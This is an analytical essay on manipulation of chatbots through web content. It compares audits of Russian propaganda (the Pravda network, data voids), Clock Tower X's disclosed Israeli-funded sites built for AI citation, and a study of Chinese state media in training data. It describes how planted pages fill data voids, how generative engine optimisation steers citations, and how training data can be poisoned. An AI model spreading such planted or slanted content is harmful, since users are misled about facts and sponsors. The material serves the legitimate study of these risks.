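The last criticism is only partly right. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that classified the claim as misinformation counted as a debunk, but one that repeated the claim with a caveat urging caution counted as misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as support only if it confirmed the claim, so some of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from different definitions.

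The choice of prompts matters more, because NewsGuard published only overall figures. A third of its prompts were malign. If every malign prompt had drawn out a false claim and no other prompt had, the result would still have been 33%. The real results were less extreme: four of the ten chatbots repeated the false story when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. Still, the overall figure doesn't show how often an ordinary user would have met a false answer.

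NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* responds to such criticisms without naming the study. It calls the leading and malign prompts "a feature, not a bug", saying that some users have an agenda and some want propaganda. It offers prompts to researchers on request. It also argues that later replications will give different results, because debunks appear and companies update their models in the meantime.

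The point about timing is good. Alyukov and colleagues reused five stories about six weeks after NewsGuard had debunked them in a widely cited report, so reliable material about them was easier to find by then. The defence of malign prompts is weaker. Such prompts fairly test whether a propagandist can misuse a chatbot, but a chatbot that will write a false story on request could do so even if Pravda did not exist.

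An earlier NewsGuard audit gives another reason to doubt that the 33% measures Pravda's influence. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a July 2024 audit in which the ten leading models repeated false stories 31.75% of the time. Those stories came from Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation that makes fake news sites and staged videos. The similarity between the two rates may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the rate depends at least as much on how NewsGuard builds its audits as on how many articles Pravda publishes.

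### How the choice of questions sets the rate

In *Talking points*, an investigation for the think tank ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 300 queries about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages, systematically varying the wording. The share of answers that cited any source attributed to the Russian state, whether open or covert, was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for questions biased in Russia's favour and 24% for "malicious" questions that demanded evidence for a fixed opinion.

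An audit's overall rate is an average of such figures, weighted by how many questions of each kind it contains:

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃,

where each p is the rate for one kind of question and each w is that kind's share of the total. With equal shares the result is 18%, which is what he reported. An auditor who asked only neutral questions would have published 11%, and one who asked only malicious questions 24%, about the same chatbots in the same week. The subject matters as well. Questions about Ukraine's military recruitment drew state-attributed sources in nearly a quarter of answers, while those about refugees drew the fewest.

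The audits of 2026 differ even more in their questions. The Global Disinformation Index, which rates the disinformation risk of news sites, asked only about data voids. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used questions built from claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

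These figures include answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 20%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all 128 answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all 128). Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not, Mistral answered "Yes". Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. In eight attempts at the question, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

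The British think tank Demos chose claims that were easier to recognise as false, such as one that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that Demos took 50 narratives from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice and tested five models on them in English, French and German. The foundation is a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary company, and is under EU and US sanctions. In 16.6% of answers, the models endorsed its material, repeated it uncritically or treated it as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims.

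OpenAI objected that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, which was available only to developers and which OpenAI has since retired. Mistral also distinguished the raw model Demos tested from its finished product. The results therefore show less about what ordinary users see, though many businesses build their own tools on such models.

The largest audit by far, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), analysed 18,263 answers that Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google's AI Overviews gave to voters' questions during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The three researchers work for or with the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which NATO accredits but does not command. Sources that hostile states own or influence were cited in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The answers were generally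 factual, and citing TASS for the date of a meeting is a much smaller failure than announcing that Russia has captured a village. However, the chatbots rarely disclosed these sources' state ties.

The same chatbot could plausibly score 5% in one of these audits and 70% in another. The audits count different things, from confirming a falsehood to merely linking to a state news agency, and their questions range from those a Latvian voter might ask to those about claims that appear almost nowhere outside Russian media.

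### How a data void produces a false answer

Sadeghi illustrates the mechanism with an example. After a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025, Russian state media claimed that it had killed a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military denied having any such instructor. Until then, the name had referred online to an obscure 19th-century Danish American immigrant.

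If someone hears the story and asks a chatbot about it, the model has learned nothing about such a pilot, so it searches the web, probably using the pilot's name. The search engine can rank only existing pages, and nearly all the matching ones come from Russian state media or sites that copy it. The model then writes its answer from those pages. Someone reading the search results might notice that every link led to an unfamiliar site, but a fluent paragraph hides that warning sign. You.com's chatbot and Meta's both repeated the story as fact.

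The arithmetic resembles that of training data. If no reliable pages match a query, as can happen with an obscure question, everything the model reads about the claim is slanted, and a single page may be enough for it to repeat the claim. On a well-covered question, reliable pages may far outnumber the pages the model reads. If they also rank well, they can take every place, and thousands more slanted pages will make little difference. Pravda's enormous output is therefore less important than it looks.

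Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested that last possibility in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 harmless falsehoods about which nothing existed online, published one web page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. In 31% of cases, the answer used the planted page's content or linked to it. Only 26.8% of those answers carried a warning. Sceptical wording reduced the success rate only slightly.

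Their experiment uses categories from Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd, who described five kinds of void in web search: breaking news, newly coined terms, terms that have fallen out of use, unusual phrasings of a familiar idea, and loaded questions that reputable sources have not answered. Propagandists can wait for some of these voids to appear and can create others themselves.

A breaking-news data void appeared during the 2026 US midterm campaign. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, a video linked to Russia and probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. It appeared on 20 October, a day after early voting began, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. The video's makers created the void by inventing the story, since nobody had reported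 on misconduct that never happened.

A government can also create a gap in coverage by silencing other people. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual European model, explains that the model's developers filtered Russian-language web text on some topics because most such text comes from inside Russia, where the law suppresses alternatives to the state's view. The censorship is presumably aimed at Russian readers, but it leaves the same gap for a chatbot that searches in Russian.

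### Whether grooming and data voids can be told apart

"Grooming" describes what somebody does and why, while a data void is a gap in the available coverage, so both can contribute to the same false answer. NewsGuard has never treated them as rival explanations. Before this dispute began, its co-chief executive, Crovitz, blamed voids in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, and Sadeghi describes them as gaps that Russian operations exploit.

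Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, topics that few reliable sources cover, but doubt that Pravda does. They argue mainly that successful grooming would make chatbots cite Pravda in response to all kinds of prompts, whereas they found citations only for narrow ones. But grooming would have that broad effect only if Pravda could outrank Reuters on widely covered questions, such as whether NATO is fighting in Ukraine. A weaker campaign would succeed only on topics nobody else had covered, and so would a website whose operator wasn't trying to influence chatbots. The narrow pattern is about as likely without a campaign as with a weak one, so it does little to distinguish the two.

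The sample is also smaller than it looks. The chatbots gave much the same answer each time, so the 34 citations should be counted as five questions out of 13. Five questions picked at random would miss all three general questions about one time in five. The test is some evidence against a more ambitious form of grooming, in which propaganda has changed what chatbots say about the war in general. The Latvian audit is much better evidence, since Pravda accounted for only 1% of its hostile-state citations. Maristany de las Casas found only two Pravda links.

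Alyukov and colleagues' second argument is stronger because it concerns the documents themselves. Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, while someone targeting voids in coverage would concentrate on obscure stories. This is evidence against precise targeting, but it is weaker evidence against a cruder plan, because an operator who copies thousands of articles a day will fill some voids without knowing where they are.

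NewsGuard overstates how thoroughly the Pravda network fills gaps in coverage. In NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), co-chief executive Steven Brill puts the average at roughly 18,000 Pravda articles for each false claim. That is close to the result of dividing the network's 3.6 million articles a year by the 207 false claims NewsGuard had found on it. The division makes sense only if every article promotes one of those claims, but the network copies whatever Russian agencies and Telegram channels put out. The same publication promotes NewsGuard's own data as the remedy. Using 30 prompts about the kind of claims NewsGuard tracks, its analysts found that leading chatbots repeated Russian false claims in 20% of cases, while a model using NewsGuard's data repeated none.

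Neither manipulation nor gaps in coverage accounts for the main finding in Latvia. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where a lack of coverage cannot be the cause. Citations of these sources also did not rise before the election, as they might have if someone had mounted a campaign to influence it, though a permanent campaign would not necessarily produce a rise. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants select sources in each language. There is plenty of professional news in Russian about Latvia and the war, but Russian state outlets produce much of it. In a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources.

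Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but a state's own language does seem to matter. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley (2026) matched citations by AI systems to a database of news ownership and found that the systems favour a country's state-controlled outlets when the prompt is in that country's language. If this happens in many countries, a Russian scheme is unlikely to be the cause.

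Ordinary search results also had this slant. *SWARM* (2026) is a collection of search results in several languages that human annotators checked for Russian propaganda, and about 18% of the pages supported it. The researchers gathered the pages on 29 and 30 January 2024, shortly before VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network and a year before anyone accused the network of grooming chatbots. A chatbot that searches the web retrieves such pages unless its developer filters them out.

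### Retrieved slant and learned slant

Most of these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so they provide little evidence about what the models had learned in training. An operator who publishes pages to fill a gap in coverage, so that chatbots will find them, has not poisoned any training data unless a developer later trains on those pages. NewsGuard conflates retrieval with training in its report, accusing Pravda of infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots but explaining the danger by describing how false text saturates training data.

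Dates can sometimes show whether a model learned a claim in training or found it through search. The answers about Volnoye referred to Russian announcements of July 2026 and gave the situation as of August, so the models had almost certainly just retrieved the information. Older stories are harder to classify because a model may have learned one years ago and still cite a page it found today. For example, a Llama model had learned the false story of American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine and recited RT's article on it. Researchers could test for this by asking the same model the same questions with search on and off. If it gives the false answer only with search on, retrieval is responsible.

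GDI ran a similar test by blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Material from those sites appeared in 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and in only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, from 10 without the block to 13 with it. GDI notes that the sample is too small to show a difference, but the result fits Sadeghi's observation that some chatbots in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other unreliable Russian sources instead. Pravda copies its stories from elsewhere, so the originals remain available when it is blocked.

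Controlled experiments show that the pages a model consults can affect its answers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), researchers gave models state-media articles to consult on territorial disputes. The models' answers then differed more between languages, especially when the articles came from outlets that governments aim at foreign audiences.

*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) offers better evidence of bias learned in training, because the researchers tested four downloadable models directly rather than search assistants. All four were based on Google's Gemma 3, and developers had adapted some of them for Ukrainian or Russian users. The researchers asked about ten disputed narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English, including the denial of Russian atrocities in Bucha. When asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation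 least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly.

Kamińska and Klynina point to the make-up of the training text, its coverage of each language and the format of the prompts to explain those answers. An investigator who saw only the answers might have accused Russia of poisoning the Ukrainian model. With only four models, their result cannot establish a general rule about national fine-tuning, but it illustrates how badly one can go wrong by inferring a developer's or a saboteur's aims from a model's opinions.

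### How much of the slant needs a manipulator

Almost all of the slant in these audits could have arisen without anyone trying to influence chatbots. Most of the hostile-state citations in Latvia were to overt Russian state media and institutions, which were publishing for human audiences long before chatbots existed. Their owners do want to persuade people, but a high search ranking and a developer who hasn't excluded them are enough to explain why an assistant cites them in Russian.

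The fabricated stories, such as a staged video of soldiers burning an effigy, are deliberate manipulation, but their makers were not necessarily thinking of chatbots. Storm-1516's stories about Ukrainian officials buying villas and yachts with Western aid reached JD Vance, then a senator, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene. Reaching members of Congress is reason enough to run such an operation without any interest in language models, although the people running it would presumably welcome chatbots repeating their stories.

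The Pravda network contributes copies of stories that others invented. It received a tiny share of citations in the Latvian audit and in Maristany de las Casas's. Its share was higher in NewsGuard's audit, where 12% of answers linked to it, but NewsGuard had chosen the stories because Pravda spread them. Even when a chatbot cites Pravda, the network may not have changed the answer, because the chatbot might have found the same claim at TASS.

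The most likely exception is in small languages. Sadeghi reports that tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots especially prone to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. A machine-translated Pravda page could be the only version of a false story in a language where other Russian outlets publish little or nothing. But chatbots can also draw on sources in other languages. Repeating those questions with Pravda removed from the search results would show whether the false answers disappear.

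## Clock Tower X, a disclosed campaign to influence chatbots

Clock Tower X, an American company, stated its aim in a contract that it filed with the US Department of Justice, whereas investigators have to infer the aim of the Pravda network. The company is run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. On 18 September 2025 it registered its work for Israel under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign interests to disclose it. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, soon quoted one item in the contract, "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the type of model behind ChatGPT. The wording is clumsy, but it almost certainly means influencing what chatbots say about Israel.

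### What Israel paid for

The Israeli foreign ministry works through the advertising group Havas, whose German branch hired Clock Tower X. The first contract was worth $6 million over four months, and most of its terms were about reaching people rather than influencing chatbots. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) lists among them at least 100 original videos, graphics and other pieces a month, 5,000 variants of them, and advertisements displayed 50 million times a month. Four fifths of the content was for platforms popular with young adults. Parscale also agreed to place pro-Israel messages with Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where he is an executive.

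Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* reports that a filing of 26 December raised the value to $9 million. In a June filing, Clock Tower X (2026) listed seven further monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October, totaling $31.5 million. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (July 2026) puts the total at $46.5 million, which is right only if the $9 million was added to the original $6 million. If it replaced the $6 million, the total is $40.5 million. The higher figure seems more likely, since The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) reported in May that the company had already received over $15 million.

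Drop Site misleadingly describes the whole sum as payment for influencing chatbots. The June filing labels every payment "Digital Advertising". Of the $13 million that The Intercept traced to subcontractors and allies, $6 million went to SparkFire, whose AI sends Americans personalised text messages about Israel. Nearly $5 million more went to a Republican strategist's firm for advertising, polling and similar work. The websites' cost is not public, but it was probably a small part of the budget.

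### The websites and their readers

The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* counted 11 sites, each with its own apparent mission. Allyvia explains how the alliance with Israel benefits Americans, Justorium covers law, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. The network began publishing articles about the war with Iran within days of the US and Israeli attack in late February 2026. Shaw's (2026) *How Trump’s Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* reports that some articles argued that Iranians had celebrated the strikes, and others tied anti-war protesters to funders linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

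Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that the team used an imitation AI platform to design the sites. Market Brew, a search modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built the platform and tested whether it drew on the team's pages. It was most likely to pick up well-sourced, tightly organised text in a factual tone, so the team could revise pages to suit AI platforms before people saw them.

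Few people saw the sites. Most get a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to Drop Site. The video at the centre of Allyvia's homepage had 364 views when Poulson looked at it.

The American Sunlight Project took the Pravda network's similarly low readership as a sign that the network was meant for machines. The same inference would have been correct for Clock Tower X, which makes it a little more credible. But this is only one case, and it came to light because of the contract.

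### What Drop Site measured

Nick Cleveland-Stout, who conducted the Drop Site investigation, looked for the network in chatbots' answers and in Common Crawl. He asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether it was beneficial for the United States to enhance military cooperation with Israel. It answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. NoonPost, an Arab news site openly hostile to Israel, describes the other tests in detail in *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026). Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity used sites from the network when answering a question about technological cooperation.

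Other journalists had found no chatbot answers citing the network. Axios searched ChatGPT using language about Israel and Hamas from one of the network's sites, and the answer cited none of the sites. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" but declined to publish data.

These results are compatible. The war between Israel and Hamas is among the most heavily reported subjects in the world, while Allyvia is one of few websites devoted to the benefits of American military cooperation with Israel. Drop Site also tested Perplexity and Copilot, which the other two outlets do not mention testing. The earlier tests took place in the spring, when search engines had had less time to index the sites. The outlets published too few questions to determine which of these differences mattered most.

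A citation also doesn't show that the site changed the answer. Perplexity might well have said "Yes" without Allyvia, since the American government has held that view for decades and published plenty of material defending it. To find out, someone would have to ask the same question many times with the site available and with it blocked, as GDI did with Russian-aligned sites. The published tests show that some chatbots found and used the pages. They support the Drop Site headline's claim about the Israeli campaign, "It's Working", only in that sense.

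The evidence about training is weaker. Common Crawl captured pages from the network 912 times between January and June 2026. Paxpoint, a site about Israel's pursuit of peace, accounted for 220 of these captures, Allyvia for 158 and Fact Signal for 108. Even if all 912 had been in a single monthly release, they would have made up less than one page in two million. Drop Site News calls this "a drop in the bucket" but cites the 250-document backdoor experiment to argue that a small number of documents could be enough. The comparison fails for the same reasons it does for Pravda.

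Cleveland-Stout also asked questions that did not appear to trigger a web search, to test whether the models had learned the network's material in training. NoonPost reports that Gemini and Copilot showed the clearest signs that they had, Perplexity showed some, and ChatGPT and Claude showed none. But an outsider cannot be sure that a commercial chatbot has not searched the web. Copilot has long relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so if its answers came from training, ChatGPT might be expected to show the same pattern. A hidden search is at least as good an explanation. The network's arguments are also common elsewhere, so a model that repeats them may have learned them from sources other than Parscale. A completion test like the one DFRLab ran on Llama, with search switched off, would provide stronger evidence.

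### What happens to the disclosure label

As FARA requires, each site carries a footer notice that names Clock Tower X as the distributor and Israel as the government it works for. The notice appears, for instance, below an Allyvia article that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February, which presents a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel as a good fit with Trump's policies. The company also sends the U.S. government copies of what it distributes, and the Department of Justice lists 16 sets for July 2026 alone.

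When the Washington Examiner asked Parscale about the network, he replied, "You didn't 'uncover' anything," because the filings already disclosed it. He denied running a "foreign influence campaign" and said it was ethical to make sure accurate information reaches AI systems. He made these comments before the Drop Site article came out, but his defence applies equally to the article's findings.

He is right that the filings are public, and journalists have relied on them for most of what they know. But to discover the sponsor, someone who asks a chatbot about Israel would have to ask for its sources, click through to one of Parscale's sites and scroll to the bottom of the page, according to The Intercept. Some chatbots show their sources without being asked, which removes only the first step.

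Drop Site tested whether chatbots would pass the label on. When asked for the latest news from Paxpoint, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the site's connection to Israel, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. This was an easy test, because the question named the site, which made its background relevant. A chatbot answering an ordinary question about military cooperation has much less reason to mention who paid for one of its sources. The published tests don't show how often chatbots pass the label on when they answer ordinary questions.

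The label could plausibly be lost before the article reaches a model. Search tools often give a model excerpts rather than whole pages, and an excerpt chosen because it answers the question is unlikely to include the footer. Developers also commonly strip menus, copyright lines and other repeated text from web pages before training on them. A notice repeated at the bottom of every page resembles this text and may be removed with it, so the model would learn the article without the one sentence that identifies its sponsor.

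### Intent without concealment

Secrecy is poor evidence that a campaign intends to influence models, and openness is no evidence against it. People who suspect poisoning tend to assume that intent and concealment go together. Clock Tower X put its intent in writing and named the sponsor, while the disguised Chinese news sites that Google calls Glassbridge hide their connections but have not been shown to target models.

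A hurried reader could easily miss the disclosure in the footer, and names such as Fact Signal and Cognitura suggest independent organisations. Clock Tower X didn't cause Perplexity's answer to omit the label, but it could have made the label more likely to survive. Its partners had studied which passages AI systems pick up. They could have put Israel's name in the opening sentence of every article, although that might have made chatbots less likely to cite it. Footers are the usual place for legal notices, so leaving the label there doesn't prove a plan to hide the sponsor, but it suggests that getting the label into chatbots' answers was not a priority.

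### Lobbying, marketing or poisoning

The law under which the company registered supports calling this lobbying, in the broad sense of trying to influence policy. FARA's definition of political activity covers any attempt to influence American officials, or any section of the American public, on US policy or on the interests of a foreign government. It covers influence "in any way", which includes messages that reach the public through a chatbot. *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026) presents the spending as a response to the failure of traditional lobbying. Craig Holman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that the campaign was "anything but normal lobbying activity" and that he had never heard of a lobbying interest manipulating search results. The novelty matters because disclosure rules rely on the audience seeing the disclosure.

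The methods come from generative engine optimisation (GEO), the marketing practice of writing and arranging web pages so that AI systems will find and cite them, much as search engine optimisation aims for a high place in Google's results. NoonPost describes a research paper, first released in 2023, that tested about 10,000 queries and found that adding citations, quotations and statistics to a page could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to about 40%. These techniques don't require false statements, and a page with better sources may deserve to be cited more often.

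In a commercial example that NoonPost documented in August 2026, the marketing company Resonance AI Technology published about 70 pieces in six weeks for a cybersecurity client. By the company's own measurements, the share of test questions for which chatbots cited the client rose from 14% to 75%. The size of the increase is doubtful, because the company was advertising its services and presumably chose the questions. Some increase is easy to believe, because a specialised product has few competing pages and 70 new ones could make up much of what a search finds.

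Israel has also bought this kind of service. Piro, an American firm that sells "AI Story Optimization" to brands, runs a site called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy on behalf of Israel's government advertising agency. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the site published more than 100 unsigned articles in less than a month, each with a question as its headline. The site also has an llms.txt file, which helps language models read a website but is of little use to people. Like Parscale's sites, it names its registered agent at the foot of each page.

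According to NoonPost, Politico's tests found that ChatGPT and Perplexity repeatedly cited Hanover when answering neutral questions about Gaza, the Israeli army and antisemitism. This is better evidence of reach than anything published about Clock Tower X. It is also a little surprising, because so much has been written about these subjects. Hanover's headlines may be the reason, since thousands of articles discuss hunger in Gaza but far fewer have a title that closely matches the question a user types. Politico did not publish the rate of citation, so the citations could be common or rare.

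A cybersecurity company and a government at war can thus buy much the same service. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* reports that American politicians are interested too. Anyone who considers Hanover illegitimate because of its technique would also have to object to the cybersecurity company. It is more defensible to object to the subject and the sponsor, because people generally discount what a government says about its own conduct in a war, and they can't do so if the chatbot doesn't name the government as the source.

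The argument for calling the campaign poisoning is that the company published text to change models' outputs. By that argument, the campaign is poisoning even though it was disclosed, and even if its text was accurate. The OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* describes the case as deliberate manipulation of training data, but it is an AI-written entry in an incident database and does not represent the organisation's official view.

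Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, told Axios it is a misconception that anyone can influence AI systems directly. He said his work only makes pages more likely to be retrieved when someone asks a question. If that was the company's only aim, it was trying to influence search results, not training data. Stouffer has an obvious interest in this milder description, but it fits his company's tests, which checked whether an AI platform would draw on existing pages.

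The sites' crawler settings could help decide between these accounts. OpenAI uses one crawler, OAI-SearchBot, to find pages for ChatGPT's searches and another, GPTBot, to collect text that it may use in training. Website owners can block either one. If Parscale's sites admitted the search crawler and blocked the training crawler, that would strongly support Stouffer's account. Admitting both would be weak evidence, because websites do so by default.

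For now, the evidence could support at most a claim of "attempted poisoning", and only if the company wanted its pages in training sets as well as search results. The phrase "GPT framing results" covers both. If a developer trains a model on the 912 captures, whether they count as poison will depend on whether the people who wrote that phrase meant training sets or search results.

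## Chinese state media in training data

Clock Tower X set out to influence chatbots, but few of its pages reached Common Crawl. More than three million documents in a dataset built from Common Crawl contain wording that the Chinese government wrote or selected, though there is no sign that anyone put it there to influence chatbots. In six studies, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this text from newspapers into training data and on to the answers of commercial models. The studies were published together as *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026).

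The study defines state-coordinated media as news that a government scripts or curates, whether it appears under the government's name or in other outlets. It uses two collections of such news. One has about 530,000 articles that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government. Chinese newspapers, including commercial ones, printed them between 2012 and 2022. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader.

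### Three million documents

CulturaX is a public dataset of cleaned web text with about 189 million documents in Chinese. Waight and colleagues compared these documents with their two collections and counted a match when two texts shared enough five-word sequences. Two research assistants read pairs that barely passed the threshold. One attributed the overlap to copying in 86% of the pairs, and the other in 95%.

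About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name, while documents about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. Most matching pages mixed passages of official wording with other material rather than being complete reprints, partly because the Chinese state imposes set phrases for sensitive subjects and other writers repeat them.

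The same researchers write in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article for general readers, that state-produced news is 41 times as common in a typical training set as Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure is misleading because they identified the state-produced news by its wording but Wikipedia pages by their web address. When they searched for Wikipedia by its wording too, the ratio fell to about 12.

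Blocking government and news sites would not keep most official text out of the training data. Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a government address or one of the 3,383 Chinese news websites on the researchers' list. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. The government and news sites supplied 7.64% of all the Chinese documents, matched or not, so blocking them would discard about 38 documents for every matched one it removed and leave nearly nine tenths of the matches in place. A longer list would do somewhat better, since the researchers probably missed some sites.

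Counting by web address also understates the problem. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* identified state media by their domains and found that they supplied only 0.2% of Chinese pages in a similar dataset. The two counts are not strictly comparable because they cover different outlets, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. The share is much higher in languages with little other text. State media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and more than half of those come from outlets under government control.

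### Phrases that commercial models can complete

Waight and colleagues could not search the training data of commercial models, so they tested what the models had memorised. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text and about as many typical of the rest of CulturaX, then gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

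A model might complete a set phrase by guessing, without having memorised it. To see how easy the phrases were to guess, the researchers counted how many different endings each opening had in a sample of CulturaX. Only about 6% of the official openings had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, many of which came from copyright notices and similar boilerplate. The official phrases were therefore harder to guess.

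A model could have picked up an official phrase from a company's website without training on a scripted article. The researchers therefore tested the models on three-sentence passages from articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models reproduced some of these too. Claude Sonnet, for instance, closely reproduced the notice introducing Xi's New Year message for 2018.

### What scripted news does to a model

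Memorised phrases don't show that the text affects a model's opinions. To test that, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They did this three times from the same starting point, using a different set of documents each time:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, which they matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
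- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length from CulturaX, after they had removed anything that resembled state-coordinated text

The researchers saved a version of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave each version the same fine-tuning in English so that it could answer questions. Each version then answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese side than the answer from a Llama 2 that had only the fine-tuning. If 50% of a version's answers were judged more favourable, that would mean no change.

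The rate was almost 80% after training on 6,400 scripted articles. The other two sets of documents raised it by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 web pages both answered that it was. The model trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

Training on Chinese web pages moved the model less than training on the scripted articles did, so extra exposure to the language cannot account for the whole effect. Unscripted Chinese newspaper coverage of the same subjects also moved it less, so something about the scripts themselves seems to matter. The researchers suspect that a model picks up key ideas more easily when they are phrased consistently.

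However, the matching was loose. Within a broad category such as "business and finance", the scripted articles could have been about the Party's achievements while the unscripted ones reported on companies. Some of the remaining difference may therefore come from subject matter.

The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. The experiment's set-up also favoured a large effect. The scripted articles made up all of the new text, in a language the model had barely learned, so almost no other text could offset their influence. They were also the last text it was trained on before fine-tuning, and recent documents tend to have more influence, as the researchers acknowledge in Good Authority. The effect was weaker when the researchers translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese, but it appeared again in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

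Training on the scripts also changed answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles. English answers shifted less. A slant learned in one language seems to carry over mainly to languages that share its tokens.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from official text in this way, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each question had been asked in. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions,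 they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, but that average combines questions where the Chinese answer was clearly more favourable with others where the English one was.

When models acted as judges, the rate for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the wider gap, so scale alone does not seem to remove it. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese than in English.

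The researchers then replaced their own questions with 952 that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern. Most came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of Chinese-language WildChat requests about Chinese politics, nearly half asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, and fewer than a third asked for information or an opinion. Any slant in those documents could reach people who never used the chatbot.

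The last study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so each country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, institutions and leaders, in the national language and in English. The less free a country's media were on the World Press Freedom Index, the more the answers in its own language favoured those in power. For the freest countries, there was little difference between the languages, or the English answers were more favourable. The researchers have since repeated the test on GPT-5.5 with 38 countries and found the same pattern.

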